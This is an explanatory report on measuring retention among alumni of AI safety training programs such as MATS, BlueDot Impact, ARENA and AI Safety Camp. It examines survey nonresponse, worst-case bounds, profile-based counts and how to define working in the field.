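# How long alumni of AI safety training programs stay in the field, and why they leave

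## Training programs, their alumni and what it means to stay in the field

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. Technical researchers try to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend (alignment), study what happens inside them (interpretability), or test them for dangerous abilities. Other people in the field advise governments, write policy or secure the computers that run the systems. The field is still small. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. In October 2026, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, put the number at two to three thousand.

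Many people who work in AI safety entered the field through a field-building program, which is a course, fellowship, camp or similar effort that aims to bring people into AI safety work or prepare them for it. A program's alumni are everyone who took part, including those who never work in the field afterwards.

The programs require very different amounts of time. Introductory courses take the least. BlueDot Impact runs free online courses that take 25 to 40 hours each, and most students begin with one on where AI is heading and what it would take for it to go well. BlueDot says it has more than 10,000 alumni. Research camps take longer. The eleventh AI Safety Camp ran online from January to April 2026, with participants working in teams on projects the organizers had selected beforehand. The organizers describe the camp as learning by doing and a chance to try out a role.

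Full-time fellowships require people to pause their other work. MATS, which began as a part-time project of Stanford students, brings fellows to Berkeley or London for 12 weeks of research under an experienced mentor. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it offers $6,400 a month plus housing and meals. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021, and fellows can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding. Someone who moves to Berkeley for three months has probably half decided to work in the field already, while someone who takes a 30-hour online course may only be curious, so there is little value in comparing retention rates between different kinds of program.

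### Why the length of stay matters

A training program pays for each participant once, but the benefit builds up over the years the participant then works in the field. Asya Bergal, who makes grants to such programs at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, describes what Bergal calls the naive case for them. Instead of spending some time on AI safety work yourself, you could spend it getting an equally talented friend to do the work "for the rest of their life", which would nearly double what you would have achieved alone. Bergal notes that this depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade similarly talented people. It depends just as much on the friend staying. If each of you would work for 40 years, a friend who stays to the end raises the total from 40 years to 80, while one who leaves after two raises it only to 42. Bergal's team gave away over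 $150 million in 2025, most of it with AI in mind, so the value of a large amount of grant money depends on people staying.

Estimates that count careers also depend on how long people stay. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of the roughly 7,000 people BlueDot had reached now have full-time AI safety roles. It reasons that if the courses made each of them even 10% more likely to join, that equals nearly 100 whole careers. But 100 careers amount to 3,000 years of work if each lasts 30 years, and 400 if each lasts four.

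How long researchers stay also changes what each year of their work costs. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) estimates that the camp spends roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher it produces. In the discussion underneath, one author assumed that each new researcher would do the equivalent of ten years of research, which comes to $3,000 per year of work at the higher figure. If the researcher stays for only three years, that rises to $10,000 per year.

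### Five measures and one invented cohort

A hypothetical program accepts 100 people, of whom 90 finish. Sixty of those 90 go into AI safety work, all at about the same time. Three years later, 45 of the 60 are still in it.

The in-field share is the percentage of a group working in AI safety on a given date, whether or not the rest ever entered. Retention is the percentage of those who entered AI safety work who are still in it after a stated time. Attrition is the reverse, the departures among people who had entered. The cohort gives all of these:

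| Measure | People counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In-field share of those accepted | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| In-field share of those who finished | 45 of 90 | 50% |
| Retention three years after entry | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| Attrition over the same three years | 15 of 60 | 25% |

The same facts therefore yield 45%, 50% or 75%, and a program could truthfully label any of these figures "still in AI safety."

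The survival curve plots the share of entrants still in the field against years since entry. In this cohort it falls from 100% at entry to 75% at year three. The leaving rate, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance that someone still in the field leaves in the next year. If it were the same every year in this cohort, it would be about 9%, because 91% of people staying each year leaves roughly 75% after three years.

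Two cohorts can have the same retention after three years but very different retention later, depending on when people leave. Suppose 12 of 60 alumni leave the field in the first year, two in the second and one in the third. The leaving rate, meaning the share of those still in the field who leave each year, falls from 20% to 4% to 2%, as you would expect if some people try the work, find it doesn't suit them and go, while the others settle. Now suppose that in another cohort of 60, two leave in the first year, four in the second and nine in the third, so the leaving rate rises from 3% to 7% to 17%. Both cohorts retain 75% at three years, but if each cohort's third-year rate continued, about 39 people would remain in the first cohort ten years after entry and about 13 in the second.

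An in-field share can't show any of this, because it doesn't distinguish people who left the field from people who never entered it. Among 100 accepted applicants, a share of 45% could mean that 45 entered and all of them stayed, or that 90 entered and half of them left. The first program has trouble getting people into jobs and the second has trouble keeping them there, so they need largely different remedies. The share can also rise while people are leaving. Suppose 60 of the 100 entered the field and 45 of them are still there. If five of those 45 leave in year four and ten other accepted applicants find their first safety job, the share rises from 45% to 50%, though only 40 of the original 60 remain.

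### What the published percentages count

Most of the percentages people cite are the share of alumni working in the field at a given time, but readers take them for retention rates. The clearest example is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which analyzed more than 600 profiles of current participants and alumni from nine fellowships. Clay found that around 80% of alumni were working in AI safety and wrote that this put the average fellowship in line with MATS on "retention rate". The 80% doesn't measure how long alumni stay, and Clay lists the percentage still in the field one, two or three years after a fellowship as a question for someone else to answer with the data.

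Calling the share of alumni now in the field "retention" makes retention look worse than it is. There can't be more entrants than alumni, so the share of alumni in the field can't be higher than the share of entrants who are still there. In the invented cohort, the first figure is 45% and the second is 75%. The share of alumni doesn't measure retention over any fixed period, though, since some of the people counted may have started work only a month before.

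Comparing two such shares can also mislead. In an earlier call for applications, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In late 2026, it reported 75% for alumni from before 2026. The five-point drop need not mean that anyone left the field, because the later group includes a year's worth of newer graduates. If the share was 80% among 200 older alumni and 65% among 100 newer ones, the combined share would be 75% even if nobody had left.

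Other programs publish figures on how many participants enter the field. LASR Labs, a 13-week research program in London, reports that 90% of its past participants went on to a job in AI safety or security. That figure includes anyone who took such a job and quit after six months. Counted the same way, the invented program could claim 60% of those it accepted, or 67% of those who finished. BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. This figure has a time limit, but it also measures only entry, and some of the roles may be outside AI safety because BlueDot also teaches biosecurity. Kairos, which runs a mentorship program and supports university groups, reports that around 80 people got into full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after taking part, but it doesn't give the total number of participants.

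Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programs, includes one percentage with the counts behind it, the Talos Fellowship's 70% of alumni (58 of 83). Thomas-Walters also proposes a clearer outcome measure for future studies: whether a person is working full time on AI safety eighteen months after the program accepted or rejected them. This specifies the date, the group and the hours, but doesn't define AI safety work.

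### Who counts as working in AI safety

People disagree most about whether alumni who work at AI companies have stayed in the field. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers but also build the most powerful models, so knowing someone's employer isn't enough to tell whether they work on safety. Clay classified fellows by team, and estimated that about 4.5% of them (around 30 people) worked at the leading AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. But a single team can do both kinds of work. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, three chose "working/interning on AI capabilities" as their category. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which carries out the first and largest stage of training a model. Another described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The third was working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which many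 people would have classed as safety work.

Jobs are easier to classify by their main aim than by their effects, because the field disagrees about the effects. In the discussion under Thomas-Walters's audit, for example, Ryan Kidd of MATS pointed to serious disagreement over whether a standard method of training models on human ratings has been good or bad for safety. Capabilities work here means work whose main aim is to make AI systems more powerful or useful, as opposed to safer. A person with a split role is classified by the work that takes up most of their time.

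Alumni include enough PhD students that the way they are classified can change any retention figure. In the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS, 48% of participants were studying for a degree of some kind, and many presumably went back to it. Some doctorates consist of safety research even if they aren't labelled that way, while others are unrelated to it. One alumnus profiled by MATS finished the program in 2022, began a PhD at a safety-focused research group in Berkeley, and has worked on alignment at Anthropic since 2024. If only employees counted as being in the field, this person would not have entered it until 2024. Classifying PhD students by thesis topic seems fairer, though a topic takes more work to check than a job title.

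Whether independent researchers count as in the field makes an even larger difference. The MATS survey drew 72 responses, from 46% of the alumni of its first four programs. Respondents had taken part between less than a year and more than two years earlier. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Counting the independent researchers raises the share in the field from 49% to 78%.

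Some of this independent work is full-time and grant-funded, and some is closer to a hobby. One respondent had a postdoctoral job on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in the evenings. Arb Research used a broad definition when it surveyed AI Safety Camp alumni, and found that 17 of 24 respondents worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. Arb based its main estimate on publications instead, looking for people who had none in the area before the camp and at least one afterwards. Anyone can check a publication record, but because it is permanent, it can't show whether someone who entered the field later left.

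Alumni who are between grants may have no position when they are surveyed, even though they don't intend to leave the field. Another alumnus, commenting under Arb's assessment, had been doing independent research for about a year and had roughly eight and a half months of funding left. If that funding ran out in month nine and a new grant arrived in month twelve, a survey in month ten would fall in the gap. A grace period of, say, six months before counting someone as having left would cover most such gaps. Alumni on the MATS extension present a related problem, because they may look settled in the field while the program is still funding them.

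Policy jobs are rarely easy to classify as inside or outside the field. A civil servant may spend a third of the week on the risks of advanced AI and the rest on broadband. ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a page from a fellowship in Cambridge, profiles a 2023 fellow who moved from a governance research center to AI governance at Microsoft, a job that could involve a great deal of work on catastrophic risk or very little. The same page still lists that fellow under the research center among alumni working to reduce risks from frontier AI. One way to decide who counts is to require that people spend at least half their time on AI safety. Another is to count full-time equivalents, as *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* does for the whole field, so that two half-time people count as one. That analysis works from a list of organizations, and a commenter objected that dozens were missing. Such gaps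 make the field look smaller than it is, and they would be a bigger problem for measuring retention, because anyone who moved from a listed organization to an unlisted one would appear to have quit.

Someone who changes employers within AI safety has not left the field. One MATS alumnus worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left to found an advocacy group, and is now at the AI Futures Project, which counts as one continuous stay. People who leave the field and return are harder to classify. Suppose five of the 45 people still present at year three in the invented cohort had spent year two at a software company. Retention is 75% if they are counted and 67% if only people with unbroken service are. Counting them suits an estimate of how much work the field gets, as long as the year away is subtracted, but a study of why people leave should record their departure.

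Whatever rules a study uses to decide who is in the field, it has to use the same ones at entry and at follow-up. Suppose a study counted the 78% of MATS respondents as entrants, including independents, and a year later counted only those with jobs. More than a third of the entrants would seem to have left the field even if nobody had moved.

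## What alumni surveys report, and who answers them

Nonresponse weakens the 78% figure from MATS's 2024 alumni survey more than any doubt about independent researchers does. The survey got 72 replies from 46% of the people in MATS's first four cohorts, so about 85 of roughly 157 alumni did not answer. The 78% represents about 56 of the 72 respondents, and the other 16 picked some other category.

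The survey ran in early to mid 2024. Measured from the end of each cohort's season to that spring, the follow-up period was about two years for winter 2021–22, a year and a half for summer 2022, a year for winter 2022–23, and little more than half a year for summer 2023. The 78% figure combines all four cohorts, so it can't show whether people leave the field over time. It could still be 78% if 90% of the newest respondents and 60% of the oldest were in the field.

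### What 46% of the answers can establish

Nobody knows what the 85 silent alumni were doing, but arithmetic limits how much they could change the result. If none of them were in the field, the in-field share would be 56 of 157, or 36%. If all of them were, it would be 141 of 157, or 90%. In general:

in-field share = (0.46 × 78%) + (0.54 × share among non-respondents)

Every ten points' difference among the non-respondents therefore moves the overall figure by a little over five.

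| Share of non-respondents in the field | Share of all 157 alumni in the field |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 78% (same as respondents) | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

The two extremes are called worst-case bounds, and they differ from a poll's usual margin of error. If MATS had chosen the 72 alumni at random, the margin would be about seven points either way. But alumni decided for themselves whether to reply, so the range is 54 points wide, equal to the percentage who didn't. A program ten times the size with the same response rate would have a range just as wide. If only people with jobs or internships are counted, the range runs from 22% to 76%.

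Both extremes are unrealistic, but the true share is more likely to be in the upper half of the range than the lower. Clay's profile count in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which includes MATS and doesn't rely on survey responses, found around 80% of alumni in AI safety. For that to be true of these 157 alumni, about 70 of the 85 non-respondents (82%) would have to be in the field, a slightly higher share than among respondents. For the true share to be as low as 50%, only about 23 of the 85 could be in the field. Such a wide gap between respondents and non-respondents would be surprising, because plenty of people ignore surveys when they are busy, including with full-time safety jobs.

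Some gap is still likely. Someone who has gone back to ordinary software work has less reason to open an email from a safety program, and may not want to explain the move to people who invested in them. The questionnaire also asked about job offers, publications and "other impactful outcomes" such as founding an organization, so alumni with achievements had more to write. Some respondents may have described their work generously because they might one day want a reference from MATS or a mentor they met there.

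Some unhappy alumni did respond. One called the experience "slightly negative" and came away feeling out of place in the field, and another had been applying for safety jobs for years and had started to doubt the point of it. It seems most plausible that between 65% and 80% of all alumni are in the field, which would mean that between 54% and 82% of the non-respondents are. This estimate rests on a judgment about how people treat surveys, and the replies alone can't rule out an overall share of 50%.

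### The 2025 MATS survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. The results appear on a web page as part of an evaluation of how MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows. The writer refers to "the most downstream outcome data we have" and discusses what to change in the next selection round, which sounds like internal work by MATS staff. But the page lists no author or publisher, so its percentages can't reliably be quoted as official MATS results.

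The writer gives no response rate. MATS counts 631 participants up to late 2026, so the 123 respondents were at least about a fifth of those who had taken part by the time of the survey, and probably more. The writer warns that the respondents lean heavily toward engaged and successful alumni, and suggests treating the results as an upper bound on the program's impact.

The ages of the cohorts matter more for measuring how long people stay. The table of results by cohort covers 106 of the 123 respondents because it starts with the fourth cohort, from summer 2023. That leaves out the three oldest cohorts, whose members had been out of the program for well over two years. Of the 106, only 20 belong to cohorts 4.0 to 5.1, and 53 to cohorts 7.1 to 8.1. (A number ending in .1 marks an extension phase, and each person counts under the latest phase they joined.) By MATS's numbering, cohort 8.0 ran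 in summer 2025, the same season as the survey, so the 33 people listed under 8.0 and 8.1 had almost no follow-up period.

Some of the percentages are based on very few people. The Cohort 5.1 extension had 36 participants, according to MATS, but the table includes only four of them. All four are at AI safety organizations, so the share is listed as 100%. By the same worst-case arithmetic, the true share among the 36 could be anywhere from 11% to 100%, unless a few more of them replied and were listed under a later cohort.

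The employer columns also overlap more than seems plausible. For each cohort, the table gives the percentage of respondents at an AI safety organization and the percentage at a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most advanced AI. These percentages correspond to about 101 of the 106 respondents at safety organizations and about 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 must be in both columns. A safety researcher at Anthropic might reasonably tick both boxes, but it is very unlikely that three quarters of all respondents had jobs like that. In cohort 8.1, every respondent counts as working at a frontier lab, though many had barely finished their fellowship. The columns may record any organization a person had ever worked with, or someone may have miscoded the answers.

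The written summary doesn't match the table either. It puts the share of respondents at AI safety nonprofits or companies at 50% to 80% or more, depending on the cohort, but the lowest figure in the table is 83%. The summary also ranks connections and a stronger résumé above skills among the ways MATS helped people. In the list underneath, better research or technical skill comes first with 32 mentions, ahead of the résumé with 30 and professional connections with 24. The summary's ranking holds only if you add connections, résumés and mentors' references together.

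The publication column is at least believable. Between 70% and 100% of respondents in cohorts 4.0 to 5.1 had published something since the program, against 40% in cohort 8.0 and 33% in 8.1. The newest alumni had had less time to publish, so their lower rates don't show that MATS got worse at teaching research.

Together, the two surveys could have measured retention directly, because both covered the summer 2023 cohort, first about half a year after the program and then about two years after it. Matching the people who answered both would show which of those in the field in 2024 were still there in 2025. But only ten people in the 2025 table belong to that cohort, so the sample would be tiny even if all ten had answered both surveys.

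Surveying the same people twice also makes retention look too high if those who leave the field are less likely to reply. Suppose 100 people are in the field at the first survey and 20 have left by the second. If 60% of the stayers answer the second survey but only 30% of the leavers do, the program hears from 48 stayers and six leavers. It would report 89% retention, when the true figure is 80%.

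Better figures may become available. Ryan Kidd wrote in the discussion under *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that MATS was preparing an updated impact analysis. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them.

### ARENA, LASR Labs and SPAR

Most programs publish less about their surveys than MATS does. In the same audit, Thomas-Walters found that only two of 17 programs gave a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims. Without a response rate, readers can't tell whether a percentage describes nearly all alumni or only the few who liked the program most.

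ARENA, a five-week course in London on the machine learning skills that safety researchers use, surveys participants in person on the last day and gets an answer from everyone who finishes. In June 2026, all 26 people who completed its eighth round responded (a 27th had left partway through). Six had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety that would start within four months, six were in a hiring process, eight were applying, and five planned to apply later. One planned to work in a neighboring field that combines AI safety and biosecurity.

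Every participant answered ARENA's survey, but they did so as the course ended, so most of the answers describe intentions. The six people with jobs had their offers before the course began, so those jobs aren't results of the course. Six other hiring processes were under way, and ARENA attributes two of them to participants' time at the course or in its host office. The previous round, which ended in February 2026, had similar results. All 29 participants responded, of whom four were in a hiring process and nearly all the others were applying or planned to.

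People finishing an intensive course surrounded by safety researchers are probably about as enthusiastic as they will ever be. ARENA asked participants how confident they were that AI safety was the right field for them, and the average answer in the June round rose from 7.4 out of 10 before the course to 8.7 at the end. These answers don't show whether that confidence lasts through six months of job applications, but ARENA could easily find out. It knows who all 55 people from the two rounds are and what each of them intended to do, so it could send them one short email a year later asking what they did.

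LASR Labs provides much less evidence for its 90% figure. Its advertisement for the winter 2027 round gives the figure without a sample size, response rate or date. An earlier advertisement gives the same 90% with a shorter list of employers, so either the cohorts in between did exactly as well as the earlier ones, or LASR updated the list without updating the percentage. LASR may not need a survey, because Thomas-Walters puts its cohorts at 12 to 16 people, and staff could know where everyone went. That would be a decent method if LASR described it, but Thomas-Walters found the 90% only in recruitment posts and found no impact report.

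SPAR, a three-month program that pairs newcomers with research mentors, publishes no outcome percentage. In its spring 2026 call for applications, SPAR says that past participants have found part-time and full-time roles in AI safety, but not how many. The closest figure comes from Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR and counts about 80 past participants across all its programs who now work full time in AI safety. Kairos used an AI agent to search for these people, and staff then checked each one by hand, keeping only those at organizations that met what Kairos calls a relatively high bar.

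The Kairos count didn't use a questionnaire, so it avoids non-response, but it can miss people whose jobs don't appear online. Kairos describes its count of 80 as conservative. If Kairos publishes the number of participants, that total will need a date as well, because the programs have grown so fast. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people into SPAR's latest round alone, and none of them have had time to get a job through it.

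| Source | People covered | Response rate | Months since the program | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 72 alumni of four cohorts | 46% | About 6 to 27 | Job or internship in alignment or control, or independent alignment research | 78% |
| MATS, 2025 | 123 alumni, 106 in the cohort table | Unknown | 0 to about 24 in the table | Working at an AI safety organization | 83% to 100% by cohort, unreliable |
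| ARENA, June 2026 | 26 who finished | 100% | 0 | Confirmed full-time safety job starting within four months | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 advertisement | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Went on to work in AI safety or security | 90% |
| SPAR, through Kairos, 2026 | Past participants in all Kairos programs | No survey | Mixed | Full-time role at a core AI safety organization | About 80 people, no percentage |

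Readers can't use the results in the last column to rank the programs, because the programs counted jobs at different times. ARENA reported 23%, counting only jobs that people already had on the last day, while LASR reported 90%, counting jobs that people took at any time afterwards.

### Getting answers from people who don't reply

The cheapest remedy is to send reminders. They raise the response rate and, if the program records when each reply arrives, also provide evidence about the people who never answer. For example, if 85% of people who answer the first email are still in the field, compared with 75% of those who answer after one reminder and 65% of those who answer after two, the share is probably lower still among those who never answer.

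In 2024, MATS had some of the data needed to compare late respondents with early ones. Several alumni answered its survey in September or later, and MATS left them out of its statistics. Two of them had chosen the capabilities category. Adding only those two would have raised the category's share from 1.4% to 4.1%, but MATS rightly objected that this would misrepresent the late group, since others had also replied late. Publishing results for the whole late group would have avoided this problem and shown whether late respondents differ from early ones.

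Programs also know a lot about alumni who never reply, including their cohort, their mentor and whether they joined an extension. A commenter under *2022 AI expert survey results* recommended comparing respondents with non-respondents on traits like these, then checking whether the traits that differ between the two groups also correlate with survey answers. Baobao Zhang and Noemi Dreksler did some of this for a 2019 survey of AI researchers.

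If a difference turns up, the program can correct for it by weighting. Suppose, for illustration, that 77 of the 157 MATS alumni had joined an extension and 80 hadn't. Suppose 48 of the first group replied, 42 of them in the field, and 24 of the second group replied, 14 of them in the field. These numbers match the real totals of 72 replies, 56 of them from alumni in the field. The extension group would then make up two thirds of the replies but only about half of the alumni. Weighting each group by its share of alumni lowers the estimate from 78% to 73%. Weighting can't correct for differences within a group, though. If extension alumni who left the field tend not to reply, the group's rate of 42 in 48 will be too high at any weight.

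The best remedy for non-response is a very short survey of a random sample of the non-respondents. The 2024 questionnaire covered job applications, publications, connections, stipends and career plans, and someone who ignored it might still answer a single question about whether they work on AI safety. A random sample represents all the non-respondents, including those who are hardest to find. Because the sample is small, staff have time to telephone people or ask a former mentor to contact them.

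If MATS staff had picked 30 of the 85 at random, reached all of them and found 18 (60%) in the field, that would suggest that about 51 of the 85 were in the field, and 107 of all 157, or 68%. The margin of error would be about eight points either way, instead of a range from 36% to 90%. If five of the 30 still refused to answer, allowing for all five being in or out of the field would add about nine points of uncertainty, but the range would still be far narrower than 54 points.

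Programs can also get people to agree to future surveys much more easily before they leave the program. All students on ML Safety Scholars, a 2022 summer course that paid a stipend, completed its anonymous survey, according to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*. A program can't count on every student replying once the payments stop, but it can ask applicants to agree to yearly follow-ups, collect a personal email address that will outlast a university account, and pay a small sum for each later reply. It can also fill gaps from public profiles. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* combined a January 2024 survey with online searches. Anonymity is harder to combine with follow-up, because a program has to know who replied to compare one person's answers over time. If an outside group held the names, alumni could admit that they had left the field without telling the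 program directly.

Whatever its response rate, a program can publish the bounds beside the headline percentage. The calculation needs only three numbers: how many people the program asked, how many replied, and how many of those were in the field. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, did part of this after Thomas-Walters's audit appeared. A staff member commented under the audit that it had nudged them to publish an impact assessment, with a response rate and an attempt to extrapolate to the people who hadn't replied. It helps to publish bounds as well, because unlike an extrapolation, they don't depend on assumptions about those people. To get bounds only ten percentage points apart, a program needs replies from 90% of its alumni, which for the first four MATS cohorts would have meant 141 people instead of 72.

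## What public career records show

Most people who ignore an alumni survey still have a LinkedIn profile, so a program can find out where its alumni work without asking them. Staff look up every participant on LinkedIn, personal websites and employers' staff pages, then count those whose current job they judge to be in AI safety. The drawback is that the count depends on that judgment and on how current the profiles are.

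BlueDot Impact tracked the careers of people offered places on an online AI alignment course it ran in 2022. The course drew 450 applications, and BlueDot offered places to 342 people. From their application forms and CVs, staff judged that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. In early 2024, staff searched each person's online presence for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and also drew on an alumni survey from that January. They counted 123 people working on AI safety roughly full time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, though 123 of 342 is 36%.

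BlueDot calls the 123 "graduates", but the 342 are people it offered a place, and in 2022 it had no reliable record of who attended or did the reading. Among those who finished, the share working in the field was probably higher than 36% (123 of 342). For example, if 250 people finished and 110 of the 123 were among them, the share would be 44%.

### Where look-ups go wrong

Studies differ in how they treat people who can't be found. BlueDot divided by all 342 people, so anyone who had no online trace and didn't answer the survey counted as outside the field, which lowers the share counted as in it. Clay's analysis of nine fellowships probably overstates that share. It includes 218 people from MATS, which counted 446 fellows by late 2025. Even allowing for fellows who joined after Clay's search, many are missing. People with safety jobs are easier to find because their employers list them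 on staff pages and they publish under their own names.

Out-of-date profiles are a bigger worry when studying attrition. Most people update LinkedIn when they start a job, but have less reason to when they leave one. A researcher who moves from a safety nonprofit to a bank will probably list the bank within a few months. One who burned out, or whose grant ended with nothing to follow it, may show the old position for a year. Profile data therefore tends to miss people who left without a new job. It can also miss people who have entered the field, such as a PhD student who switched to a safety topic without changing universities. Programs' own alumni pages, such as ERA's, go out of date too.

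Someone also has to decide whether each job counts as AI safety work. Clay extracted the data with AI tools, then made this judgment by hand. Asked by a reader for the definition, Clay said there was no formal one and described the process as eyeballing. Clay had produced the results very quickly and presented them as directional. BlueDot's phrase, "work motivated by AI safety", is also loose, because an outsider can't tell a person's motive from a job title.

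A short formula shows how much such errors matter:

measured share = (true share × fraction of insiders recognized) + (share outside the field × fraction of outsiders wrongly counted)

If 70% of a group work in AI safety, someone reading their profiles might recognize 95% of them but also wrongly count 40% of those who don't, because their profiles are old or their employers seem to do safety work. The measured share would then be 66.5% plus 12%, or about 79%. If the measured share is 80% and the reader again recognizes 95% of those in the field, the true share is 84% if the reader wrongly counts none of the others, 80% if the reader counts 20% of them, and 73% if the reader counts 40%.

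Checking the error rates takes fairly little work. A second person can classify a sample of the profiles without seeing the first person's answers, and staff can email a few dozen randomly chosen alumni to ask whether their classification is right. Neither BlueDot nor Clay reports doing either check. BlueDot could have used its alumni survey as a check, because staff had both a profile and a personal account for everyone who replied. Instead, BlueDot combined the two sources and didn't say how often they disagreed.

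### The two 80% figures

Clay's dataset covers 647 people from fellowships that Clay thought could lead directly into a job. The largest group is from MATS, followed by the AI governance research organization GovAI (118 people), ERA (84) and Pivotal (67). The rest come from five smaller programs.

The 647 include people who were still in a fellowship. This raises the share counted as in the field, since almost any reader would put a current fellow doing AI safety research in that group. Clay doesn't give the number of current fellows. If there were 100 and Clay counted all of them as in the field, the share among the 547 former fellows would be 76%. With 150, it would be 74%. Some former fellows may also have been in another fellowship rather than a job, since about one in nine of the 647 had gone on to another one.

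Clay pointed to MATS's similar figure as a check but agreed it would be surprising if all nine fellowships matched MATS. MATS accounts for a third of the people in the dataset, so if 80% of its fellows and 65% of everyone else were in the field, the overall figure would be 70%. Either the other programs do about as well as MATS, or Clay read the profiles generously. Because there was no written definition and the count included current fellows, the true share for former fellows seems more likely to be in the low or mid 70s than 80%.

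The MATS figure is harder to check. In a comment on the 2024 alumni survey (in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*), Kidd wrote that the survey data were incomplete, but that MATS was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up working. Kidd added that this information was usually public and that MATS would share it later. MATS doesn't seem to have published the records, the date it looked them up or its rules for classifying jobs. It has published only a single percentage, which it words differently in different places.

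In a fundraising appeal for MATS's 2026 programs, Kidd wrote that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. In its call for summer 2026 applications, MATS gave the figure as about 80% of alumni, with no cutoff date. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded around the start of 2026, Kidd said that 80% of all 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, a group that included independent researchers living on grants. For the autumn 2026 program, MATS again limited the figure to alumni who graduated before 2025.

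These versions describe very different numbers of people. MATS was taking about 100 fellows twice a year, so perhaps 250 of the 446 had graduated before 2025. Eighty percent is about 200 people if it applies only to those earlier graduates, and 357 if it applies to all 446.

The figure Kidd gave on the podcast can hardly be right as stated. Kidd also told The Cognitive Revolution that about 75% of fellows continue into an extension of six months or more. If the 446 include the hundred or so fellows from summer 2025, around 75 of them were still on the extension when Kidd spoke. That leaves 371 people, and 96% of them would need permanent jobs to reach 357. More likely, Kidd was recalling the figure for older alumni, or the records list fellows on the extension as employed in the field. The share who have "gone on to get" a job also measures entry into the field, like LASR Labs's 90%.

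In a September job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS describes its understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will decide what career data to collect and how often, and will consolidate the older records. MATS plans to supplement the data it gathers automatically by asking fellows, mentors and research managers. The analyst will also design ways to verify the data, including review by a random sample of informed evaluators. Such reviews could supply the error rates that are missing from every published look-up. MATS wanted the analyst to start by December 2026, so results are some way off.

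There seems to be no published count of how many GovAI, ERA, Pivotal or Horizon fellows were in the field in 2025 or 2026. Clay's dataset includes the first three programs, but Clay published only the combined share, 80%, which reveals almost nothing about any one program. About 129 of the 647 people were outside the field, and the combined share doesn't rule out the implausible case that they included all 118 GovAI fellows. Clay offers the raw data on request, deciding case by case because it contains personal information, so someone with access could calculate each program's share.

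Horizon isn't among the nine. Its fellows work on technology policy in US government offices and think tanks, and their careers would be among the hardest to classify from a profile. A congressional office's staff list, for example, may give a person's title but not how much of their work involves AI.

### Why AI Safety Camp's figure is 5 to 10%

Arb Research looked up 101 people who took part in the fourth, fifth and sixth AI Safety Camps, and estimated that 5 to 10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers who otherwise would not have joined the field. This is far lower than Clay's 80%, mostly because Arb's estimate excludes non-researchers and people who would have joined the field anyway.

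Arb chose those three camps because enough time had passed for participants to publish something, and because all three ran online. Its staff compared each person's publications before and after the camp. They found that:

| What counts | People | Share of the 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Any writing on AI or AI safety, including forum posts | 67 | 66% |
| Any publication on AI or AI safety | 48 | 48% |
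| First publication after the camp, leaving out the camp project and its follow-ups | 21 | 21% |
| The same, with no earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 | 8% |

The share falls from 66% to 8% because the criteria change from row to row, not because anyone changed jobs. Of the 48 people with a publication, 27 are left out of the third row because they had published before the camp or had published only their camp project and follow-up work. Another 13 are left out of the fourth row because they already had research experience, so they might well have moved into safety without the camp. Clay would have counted anyone in these groups who had a safety job, however they got it.

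The last step may be too strict, because it excludes people with a background in ordinary machine learning, and a camp can persuade such people to work on safety. It may also be too lenient. Arb acknowledges that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight might have entered the field without it.

The estimate also rests on only eight people, so sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. Arb is 70% confident in its range of 5 to 10%, but sampling error alone would produce a 70% range of almost exactly that width. Arb's range therefore leaves very little room for the possibility that it misjudged some of the eight. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment and two of Arb's founders are alumni of the camp, though Arb chose the lowest of the four rows for its main estimate.

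Arb also surveyed participants from every camp, so the survey answers can be roughly compared with the public records. Four of the 24 respondents (17%) believed the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was not pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the rate would be 4 of 249, or 1.6%. The 8% from public records falls between the two, as you would expect if people the camp had helped were more likely to answer. Arb trusted the records more, which seems right, though the 8% is based on what its staff inferred rather than what participants believed.

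The rest of the gap between 8% and 80% comes from who gets into each program and at what stage. The closest figure in Arb's table to Clay's measure is the 48% with a publication, which is still 32 points lower, though the comparison is loose because a publication isn't a job. The camp introduces people to research, often before they have decided on a career, while Clay picked fellowships that take people just before their first safety job.

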